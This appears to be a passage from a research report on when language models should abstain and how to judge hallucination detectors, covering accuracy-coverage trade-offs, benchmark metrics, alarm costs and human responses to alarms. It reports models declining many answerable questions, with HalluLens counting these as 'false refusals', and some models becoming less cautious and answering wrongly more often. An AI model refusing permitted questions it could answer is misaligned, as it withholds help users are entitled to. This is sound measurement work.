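An operator who wants to remove only some of the errors can lose far fewer correct answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method that uses only prompts. The model lists the facts it would need to answer a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if its average confidence reaches a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

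At a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. The average model declined about 100 questions, 69 of which it had answered correctly when simply told to reason and then choose. It therefore lost about 10% of its correct answers and avoided about 30% of its wrong ones, or roughly two correct answers lost for each error avoided. Declining questions at random would have lost between six and seven correct answers for each error avoided.

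Coverage didn't change smoothly with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' confidence ratings were bunched together. An operator who wanted 70% coverage could not have got it with any setting tested.

TruthfulQA is also now a poor test. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, scored 89% on it without abstaining, the same as GPT-5.5. *HalluLens* reports that the questions have leaked into training data and that some reference answers are wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, a model may lose a point for a correct answer or for sensibly declining.

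Şenol's second test may be more informative, though it had only 300 questions and five models. The models had to write their own answers to short questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Wrong answers fell by a third, from 41.2% of all questions to 27.4%, while correct answers fell by about 5%, from 58.8% to 55.6%. The 5% is a net loss, because the longer prompt also changed some answers. This trade-off is much better than on SimpleQA, but the models still answered more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly.

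### Models that abstain on their own

Many models decline some questions even without a detector, which creates the same trade-off. One task in *HalluLens* asks 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages. *HalluLens* counts every abstention on this task as a "false refusal" because nearly all models have trained on Wikipedia. The last column of the table gives wrong answers as a percentage of the questions each model tried to answer, while the two columns before it give percentages of all questions.

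| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 19% | 24% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate of the 13 models tested, but it declined to answer 56.77% of the questions. GPT-4o gave 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Llama, and about 32 more wrong ones. The share of correct answers lost is smaller than 56.77%, because some of the answers Llama withheld would have been wrong. A model can train on a page and still fail to reproduce the facts on it.

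The table doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-405B or GPT-4o was better at telling which questions it would get right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is wrong on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Models can be compared fairly only when they answer the same share of questions, as Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B did. Both declined 57%, and Claude was wrong twice as often.

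The newer of the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas declined to answer far less often than the older one. It gave 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Most of that difference could come from guessing more often.

For long answers, *HalluLens* found no trade-off between answering more often and being accurate when it compared GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o declined almost no requests, while Llama declined 9%. Wikipedia supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims, compared with 57% of Llama's. A model that knows more can answer more often and also be more accurate.

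An external detector has one practical advantage over a model trained to abstain. An operator can move the detector's threshold to choose how to balance blocking wrong answers against keeping correct ones, while the trained model offers only one balance. Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, and tried three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards, so changing the reward would have made a hospital's model little more cautious than a quiz app's.

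### What the AA-Omniscience scores mean

The latest figures for models that abstain on their own come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the company's test, which had 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without a search tool, and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" mostly means the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8.

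The company now uses a version with 3,000 questions. The table shows the leaders in early December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Measure | Definition | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Hallucination rate | Incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

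The first two measures are enough to work out the third for Fable 5.2. Out of 100 questions it got 79 right, and its net score was 67, so it got about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. Those 12 are 57% of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, though because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Only about 12% of all questions got a wrong answer, or 13% of those that got a clearly right or wrong one, which is much lower than a "hallucination rate" of 57% suggests.

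Gemini's 4% is likewise a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. It gave a wrong answer to 4% of those questions and abstained or was partially correct on the rest. The share of its answers that are wrong depends on how much it knows. If a model got 80 of 100 questions right, it would get 4% of the other 20 wrong, or 0.8 questions, so about 1% of its answers would be wrong. If it got only 20 right, it would get 3.2 of the other 80 wrong, or 14% of its answers.

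Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must be well below Fable 5.2's. The third-highest net score was 64, so Carbon's was at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 requires about 65% of questions correct and 1.4% wrong. Carbon therefore gave at least 14 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable, and roughly 8 to 11 fewer wrong ones. Fable ranks higher on net score because the score weights correct and wrong answers equally. An operator who weights errors several times more heavily could reasonably prefer Carbon.

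The rankings differ because accuracy counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way, while the hallucination rate gives no credit for correct answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model with that rate that answered 5% of the questions correctly would still rank third, despite giving more wrong answers than right ones. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of 36 models in November 2025.

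The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered six of the questions it now declines. It would get 85 right and the same 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 80%. The rate is a fair measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, but a bad guide to how often a reader will be misled. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy twice as much weight as the hallucination rate in the company's overall index.

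### More caution or a better curve

A model or system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, which moves it along its accuracy-coverage curve. More knowledge, access to the right documents, or better detection of answers that are likely to be wrong can shift the whole curve upwards, so that it makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

Zhang and colleagues separate two of these sources with an equation for the share of given answers that are wrong:

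risk = *r* / *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is *r*/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*. Here *r* is the share of answers that were wrong before any change, *c* is coverage (the share of questions answered), *A* is the net number of answers corrected divided by the number given, and *D* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then withholds 25 answers, 20 of them wrong and five correct. It still gives 75 answers, 20 of them wrong, so its risk is 0.4/0.75 − 0 − 0.8 × 0.25/0.75, or about 27%. If training also corrects five of the wrong answers it still gives, risk falls to 20%.

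Zhang and colleagues used the equation to ask why models trained to abstain made fewer errors than ordinary models with a detector. At equal coverage, about 84% of the answers that TruthRL models withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% of those that semantic entropy blocked from the ordinary models. TruthRL's whole advantage therefore came from better answers. The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and added a detector afterwards. This training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, by 3.6 percentage points on average. With a probe as the detector, these models had slightly lower average risk than the TruthRL models, though their risk was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

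Better self-assessment can lower the error rate at a given coverage, the share of questions answered, without changing the answers themselves. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered science questions and then checked its own answers. Ranking the answers by this check instead of by average token probability cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. If the operator allowed 10% errors, coverage rose from under 1% to 46%. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the error rate at 80% coverage fell from 44.4% to 39.5%. On that benchmark, adding up the token log-probabilities worked better than the check.

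Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score didn't change. This looks like a move along the curve towards less caution.

Fable 5.2, by contrast, gave a clearly right or wrong answer to about 91% of questions, the same as Fable 5.1, but its selective accuracy was 87%, up from 74%. The true gain is probably larger, because Fable 5.2 was tested on version 1.1 of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy and on which most models score lower. Fable 5.2 must know more than Fable 5.1, because better self-assessment can't explain all of the roughly 12 extra correct answers per 100 questions. Each model left only about 9 questions in 100 without a clear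 answer, so choosing those better could not have added 12 correct answers.

The shift is much bigger over a longer period. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, after getting 36% of the original questions right and about 31% wrong. A year later, the leader got more than twice as many right and fewer than half as many wrong. Most recent progress at the top of this ranking therefore reflects greater knowledge. Some models have also become less cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points of net score over its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

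Google's models, by contrast, have come to hallucinate less. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times the best model's 26% to 28%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% must reflect more caution, better self-assessment or both, but a single result can't show how much of each. Finding out would require making Carbon answer the questions it declines and counting how many it gets right.

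The test allows no search, so none of this progress comes from retrieval. An assistant that can search a hospital's guidelines has a different curve, which the hospital would have to measure on its own questions.

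## How accurate must a detector be before it does more good than harm?

A curve of accuracy against coverage shows which trade-offs are possible, but choosing one depends on how much worse it is to let a false claim through than to withhold a correct one, and on how often the model is wrong to begin with. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, roughly what the best probes achieve on long answers, can be useful on one model and a nuisance on another. If people have to act on the alarms, the detector's value also depends on whether they still pay attention to them. One well-known estimate puts the minimum for a useful aid at about 70% reliability, but it rests on few studies and is a poor threshold for hallucination detectors.

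### The cost rule

Suppose that a claim has probability *p* of being false. Let c_miss be the cost of letting a false claim through and c_block the cost of withholding a correct one. Showing the claim has an expected cost of *p* × c_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

The threshold for blocking a claim depends only on how bad it is to show a false claim compared with blocking a true one. A quiz app might treat both mistakes as equally bad, so it should block claims that are more likely false than true. A hospital might consider a wrong dose 99 times as bad as a missing one. It should then block any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, even though nearly all the doses blocked near that threshold would be correct.

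The rule is a variant of one from pattern recognition, where a classifier with a "reject option" may decline to classify a difficult case. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns one cost to a wrong classification and another to abstaining, and that the classifier should abstain whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Abstaining has the same cost whether or not the withheld answer was right, so the threshold becomes the cost of abstaining divided by c_miss. This version fits a nurse who has to look up the dose elsewhere after any blocked answer. If the cost of a miss is nine times that of a blocked answer, Chow's version gives a threshold of 11% and the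 rule above gives 10%, so the choice between them rarely matters in high-stakes use.

Both versions need *p* to be a real probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and most detectors' scores are not probabilities at all. An operator can estimate *p* by labelling a sample of claims from their own system and calculating what share is false at each score.

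If the detector gives only a yes-or-no flag, the best estimate of *p* for a flagged claim is the detector's precision. Blocking every flagged claim then does more good than harm if letting one hallucination through is worse than losing the correct claims that are blocked, on average, for each hallucination caught.

That test can still lead an operator to set the threshold too low. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the lower threshold produced three false alarms per hallucination caught overall, but nine extra false alarms for each of the two extra hallucinations it caught. If missing a hallucination is five times as harmful as losing a correct claim, the lower threshold is better than no detector, but the original threshold is better still.

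Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general condition. If *b* is the base rate, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds more than this many points of recall:

(1 − *b*) / *b* × c_block / c_miss

In the example, this comes to 9 × 1/5, or 1.8. Lowering the threshold added 20 percentage points to recall and 20 to the false positive rate, a ratio of only 1.

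### The better the model, the less an alarm means

The table applies a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate to 1,000 claims from models of different quality. Blocking every flagged claim does more good than harm if letting one false claim through is worse than losing the number of correct claims shown in the last column.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Break-even cost of a miss |
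|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 60 | 80 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% | 14 |

The number of hallucinations caught falls twentyfold across the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, because most claims are correct in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 7 here. When one claim in five is false, an alarm raises the odds from 1:4 to 7:4, so a flagged claim is probably false. When one in fifty is false, an alarm raises the odds from 1:49 to 1:7, so a flagged claim is probably correct.

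A hospital that switched from a model with a 20% error rate to one with a 2% error rate would be much better off, but its detector might start to do more harm than good. Assume the detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly blocks 10% of correct ones, and that missing a false claim does five times as much harm as blocking a correct one. In every 1,000 claims from the old model, the detector prevents as much harm as blocking 700 correct claims would cause, and it blocks only 80. With the new model, it prevents the equivalent of 70 and blocks 98. The hospital would have to raise the detector's threshold or stop blocking claims. To keep precision at 64% on the new model without losing recall, it would need a detector with a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

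*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same problem in programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. It took 2% as a realistic share of invented references in conference submissions. At that rate, the best of the independent checkers would find one invented reference for every 6 to 10 flags, and the worst would find fewer than one for every 35. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of the invented references, but their false-positive rates were 16% and 70% respectively.

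Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false-positive rate of 5%, but it caught only 48% of invented references. If 2% of 1,000 references were invented, Sonnet would catch about nine more of them than Gemini but raise about 109 more false alarms. Sonnet is the better choice only if missing an invented reference is more than 12 times as bad as wrongly flagging a real one. It isn't obvious that missing one is that much worse, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a flag is an accusation against a named author.

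Giving a checker more tools didn't necessarily help. When GPT-5.1 could search bibliographic databases, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference when a single database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. The researchers did much better by running their own rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. With Sonnet as the second stage, recall was 99% and the false-positive rate was 3.7%, which would give a precision of about 35% at a 2% base rate. They regard these results as an upper bound, because they developed the checker alongside the test.

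*HalluPeer* (2026) presents a starker choice. It tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, and expert annotators had found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews. A specially trained Qwen model flagged 272 reviews, including all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms. Qwen thus caught three more of these reviews but raised some 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each additional review caught. An editor who only needs a shortlist for human screening might accept that, but Qwen's flags are wrong too often to justify rejecting reviews automatically.

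Precision can also vary widely within one organisation. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) ran a detector of economic announcements on three sets of candidate dates. The share of its detections that were false was 0% where every candidate was real, 9% where 82% were real, and 82% where about 10% were real. The combined share, 59%, did not describe any of the three sets. A detector checking a hospital assistant would have the same problem if the assistant were rarely wrong about common drugs and often wrong about rare diseases. A single precision figure for the whole hospital would make the detector's alarms about common drugs look more trustworthy than they are.

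### False alarms add up over a long answer

A false-positive rate of 10% per claim is much worse when one alarm is enough to stop a whole answer. If an answer has *n* correct claims and the detector makes its mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *F*)^*n*

where *F* is the false-positive rate per claim. For 20 claims and a rate of 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The system would block nearly nine in ten flawless answers. To keep that share to 5%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per claim, roughly a fortieth of the original rate.

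Raising the threshold enough to reach a 0.26% false-positive rate would eliminate most of the detector's recall. Signal detection theory, which Meyer and Kuchar use, often assumes that the scores of correct and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a detector with 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate would have only about 16% recall at 0.26%. With real scores, recall at 0.26% may be higher or lower than this, and it can't be determined from recall measured at 10%.

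*OptArgus* (2026), which tests a system that looks for hallucinations in mathematical models written by AI, reports two useful measures for 484 error-free cases: the share in which the system reported nothing and the average number of false findings per case. By these measures, the detector in the example of 20 correct claims would report nothing on 12% of flawless answers and average two false alarms per answer.

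If the detector's mistakes were correlated, flawless answers would still average two false alarms each, but the alarms would be concentrated in fewer answers. In the extreme case, the detector would flag all 20 claims in one flawless answer out of ten and none in the others, so the system would block only 10% of flawless answers. More realistically, the mistakes would be partly correlated. If the false-positive rate were 2% on four fifths of answers and 42% on the rest, which still averages 10%, the system would block about 47% of flawless answers.

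Such correlations are likely, because detectors often perform poorly across a whole topic. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real references to papers published after its training data ended, compared with 41% of older ones. A correct bibliography of recent papers would therefore set off many false alarms at once. Correlation lowers an operator's total number of blocked answers, but some users have far more answers blocked than others. In the example above, people who asked about the difficult topics would almost never get an answer.

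Correlation also affects misses. If an answer contains five false claims and the detector has an independent 70% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the misses share a cause, such as an error in the source document, all five may get through.

One remedy is to set the threshold by the false-positive rate for a whole answer. The detector in *The Detectability Gap* checks a draft at 31 points, and its threshold caps the combined false-positive rate across them. However, the cap is 30%, and the paper says this needs checking against the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

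Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all flags. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks messages between AI agents that control energy systems, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The procedure works on p-values, which for a detector estimate how often a correct claim would score at least as high as this one. For an answer with 20 claims and a limit of 5%, it works like this:

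1. Sort the claims from the lowest p-value to the highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 0.25%, the second lowest with 0.5%, and so on, up to 5% for the twentieth.
3. Find the last claim whose p-value is no higher than its limit, and flag it along with every claim before it.

A flawless answer then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the p-values are accurate and independent. The test is less strict for an answer with many suspicious claims, because each flagged claim raises the p-value cutoff slightly. A weak detector, though, will usually still miss a single false claim among 19 correct ones.

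### When people stop responding to alarms

The base-rate problem also affects intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for attacks that are rare among millions of harmless events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits how well these systems work. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. In an example from a lecture in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is an attack and the system classifies 90% of both attacks and normal traffic correctly, so about 92% of its alarms are false. According to the lecture, people may ignore or switch off a system that often raises false alarms.

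The argument also applies to hallucination detectors because it depends only on arithmetic. Language models make mistakes far more often than networks come under attack, so the problem is milder, but it gets worse as models improve.

Sending flagged claims to a person avoids losing correct answers, but someone has to check every flag. At a base rate of 2%, the detector in the table flags 112 of every 1,000 claims. At two minutes each, checking them would take nearly four hours and find 14 errors, or one every 16 minutes. Since a check takes about as long whether the claim is true or false, Chow's fixed cost applies here. Checking is worthwhile if missing one error is worse than having to make eight checks, assuming that the checker always reaches the right verdict. Wrong doses easily meet this condition, but it is harder to ensure that the checker keeps checking the flags.

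Alarm fatigue, or the "cry wolf" effect, is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. Manzey and colleagues studied it in 2014 with a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They varied how often real faults occurred, so that precision ranged from 10% to 90%, but left the alarm's ability to recognise faults unchanged. When participants had no way to check an alarm, most of them either followed nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one. Participants ignored nearly every alarm only when precision was 50% or lower. The detector in the table above falls below 50% precision once the base rate drops to 10%.

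Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was real, even when checking took more effort. They ignored more when their other work became more demanding. A lawyer with the source document open is therefore less likely to ignore alarms than a nurse on a busy shift. The participants were operating a simulation, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide to how either would behave.

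Staff find fewer false claims when they ignore some alarms. If they check a random half of the alarms in the 2% example, they find 7 of the 20 false claims, an effective recall of 35%. A detector with 40% recall would find 8 if it raised so few false alarms that staff checked every alarm. This is a reason to set the threshold higher than the cost rule alone would give.

People also react when alarms fail to appear. In a 2010 experiment, Gérard and Manzey found that people followed alarms without checking roughly 25% less often when precision fell from 90% to 70%. They also trusted silence roughly 25% less often when its reliability fell from 98% to 93%. With a good model, readers have good reason to trust silence but little reason to trust an alarm. In the 2% example, 99.3% of the claims without a flag are correct.

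### The 70% estimate

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the point at which an unreliable aid becomes worse than none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automatic aid. For each of 35 comparisons, they recorded whether the aid significantly improved performance, significantly worsened it or did neither. They fitted a straight line relating this result to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

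Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, nine of them from the original set, and measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was significant. They put the break-even point at 65% reliability, in line with the earlier estimate, but with a wide confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in results. An aid with 67% reliability helped a great deal in one artificial search task, while an aid with 60% reliability in a flight simulation did great harm in some conditions and apparently none in others.

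The estimate also depends on 2 of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover point. Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable link between precision and benefit, or between recall and benefit, so the data don't support a minimum for either.

Even a well-supported figure would be hard to apply to hallucination detectors, because reliability counts every correct claim that the detector does not flag as a success. In the 2% example, the detector judges 896 of 1,000 claims correctly, a reliability of nearly 90%, although seven out of eight alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 98%. The 70% estimate and the 70% recall in the example are also different quantities, so a supplier could not use one as evidence for the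 other.

The aviation researchers had the same difficulty assessing software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software's reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted many of the harmless encounters it had rightly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a universal minimum exists. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and an alarm could do together. They measured each one's ability to tell real problems from harmless cases by *d′*, the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. The best achievable combination is roughly

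*d′*(together) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(aid)² − 0.3 × *d′*(person) × *d′*(aid))

If a person and an aid each have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. An aid with half the person's sensitivity adds almost nothing, even if the person uses it perfectly. It does harm only if the person trusts it too much. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, this is a real risk because people may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

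The calculation assumes that the person and the aid have independent information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when their information overlaps and the person doesn't allow for it. Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is small, but the AI has to be better to help as the overlap grows, and a weak one makes decisions worse when the overlap is large. A detector that judges a legal citation by how plausible it looks may therefore add little for a lawyer who does the same, and may make the lawyer overconfident. A detector that looks up the case could help even if it made more mistakes.

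### Newer studies with AI aids

Newer experiments don't support a fixed limit of 70%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in an animation of moving dots. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy and the AUROC of its confidence score, which measures how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, as a hallucination detector would.

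| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Every version helped, including the one that was right only 55% of the time. But guessing among four colours would be right 25% of the time, so these percentages aren't equivalent to the reliability of a yes-or-no alarm. The results for the confidence score are more useful. Compared with confidence that carried no information, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 raised people's final accuracy by only 2 points, while one with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of the best probes on long answers, raised it by 6. Participants also learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds, feedback that few hospital staff get, so they had an unusually good chance to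 find out when to trust the AI.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested hallucination warnings. Twelve people answered questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI-written answers, some of which contained planted errors. They got 78% of the questions right without highlights, 84% with suspicious sentences highlighted in one colour, and 87.5% with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements. The difference between one colour and two could be due to chance.

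The detector in that experiment was unusually accurate. It flagged all 104 hallucinated sentences and only 19 of the 501 supported ones, a false-positive rate of about 4%. GPT-5 both wrote the answers and checked them. Because 17% of the sentences were hallucinated, each flag was much more likely to be correct than it would be with a model that hallucinated less often.

In a further test, the researchers reversed the detector's labels for half of the answers. Participants got 79% of the questions right when the labels were reversed and 90% when they were not. The reversed labels seem to have removed the benefit of highlighting without making people much less accurate than they were with no highlights. But the questions differed between conditions, this test always came last, and the researchers had told everyone that the highlights could be wrong.

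Wrong advice can make people less accurate. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) looked only at cases in which the AI was misleading. The AI's advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. These figures don't show whether the AI did harm overall, because they exclude cases in which it was right.

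Highlights can also draw attention away from errors elsewhere. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people look for faulty chocolate bars in pictures with help from a simulated AI. A box around the suspected fault made them faster, and it helped when it was in the right place. When the box was around an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people missed more faults because they spent less time searching the rest of the picture. They also cite studies of mammography in which computer-generated marks helped weaker readers but made the strongest ones worse. A false alarm on one sentence of a patient summary could similarly distract a doctor from a false sentence further down. The cost rule leaves this out because it treats each claim separately.

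Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether a detector helps. When Kamei and colleagues added short explanations to the two-colour highlights, participants tended to rank this version the most useful of the four. But their accuracy was no higher with the explanations (87%), and they opened the source documents less often, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12.

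## How can an operator know that a detector will perform as tested?

To weigh missed errors against false alarms, an operator needs to know the detector's recall and false-positive rate on their own system's answers. Researchers and suppliers often publish an AUROC on a public benchmark instead, which doesn't determine either rate. Some detectors with an AUROC of about 0.8 on familiar data did little better than guessing on a different kind of data, so an operator has to test the detector on their own data. A few hundred expert labels can be enough to put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but showing that a detector almost never misses an error can take about 15,000.

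### What a high AUROC leaves out

A detector's AUROC is its average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. In half of that range, the detector would flag most correct claims, so nobody would choose a threshold there. Two detectors can have the same AUROC of 0.9 but rank hallucinations differently. Detector A might give 80% of hallucinations a higher score than any correct claim and score the rest at random, while detector B might spread all the hallucinations evenly among the top-scoring fifth of correct claims.

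| False-positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A law firm that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% should choose A, because B would be almost useless at that rate. If the firm can tolerate 20%, B is better. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a detector's AUROC can even rise while the detector gets worse at the threshold in use.

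In *REALIS* (2026), a test of programs that detect AI-generated images, one program had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest images but a recall of only 12% at the default threshold of 0.5. Its recall was low because it gave almost every image, real or generated, a score below 0.5. A lower threshold would help, but the operator would need labelled images to find it. A high F1 can mislead too, since the program with the second-best F1 on those images flagged 59% of the real ones as generated.

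A detector can also get a high AUROC by recognising the type of task instead of the hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined results on RAGTruth, which mixes summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. A small Llama model had hallucinated in 86% of the texts written from data and in about half of the other responses. The paper's "naïve classifier", which flagged every text written from data and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71, while three published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75. One of them, ReDeEP, scored 0.40 on the texts written from data, which is worse than guessing. An operator already knows which task the assistant is doing, so a detector that mainly recognises the task is of no use.

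Rathmayr and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own results. Their best combined detector had an AUROC of 0.924 on all answers together, but an average of 0.896 when they calculated it separately for each of the six answering models. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares every AUROC above 0.85 with the AUROC of a simple method that uses only the surface text, and treats a gap of less than 0.05 as a warning sign. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same comparison.

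### One prediction, many scores

Two detectors with scores from different benchmarks may have been doing different jobs. Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks in three respects:

- Where the errors come from. Some benchmarks collect the mistakes that models make in ordinary use. Others provoke mistakes, for instance by withholding the document that a model needs, or plant them in correct text.
- What counts as an error. Some have a single yes-or-no label, while others separate contradictions from unsupported additions. One even has a category for benign hallucinations.
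- Which unit gets a score. It can be a whole answer, a claim, or a stretch of text.

A detector's score can depend on the unit used to mark errors. In an example by Belikova and Rykov, one identical prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. Annotators also disagree about boundaries. In 22% of 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same texts, both annotations marked the same places, but one set of boundaries lay inside the other. The researchers propose a metric that doesn't penalize such differences, but they also show its weakness. A detector that marked only one character in each faulty passage would get a perfect score on it, compared with 0.03 on a common measure of overlap.

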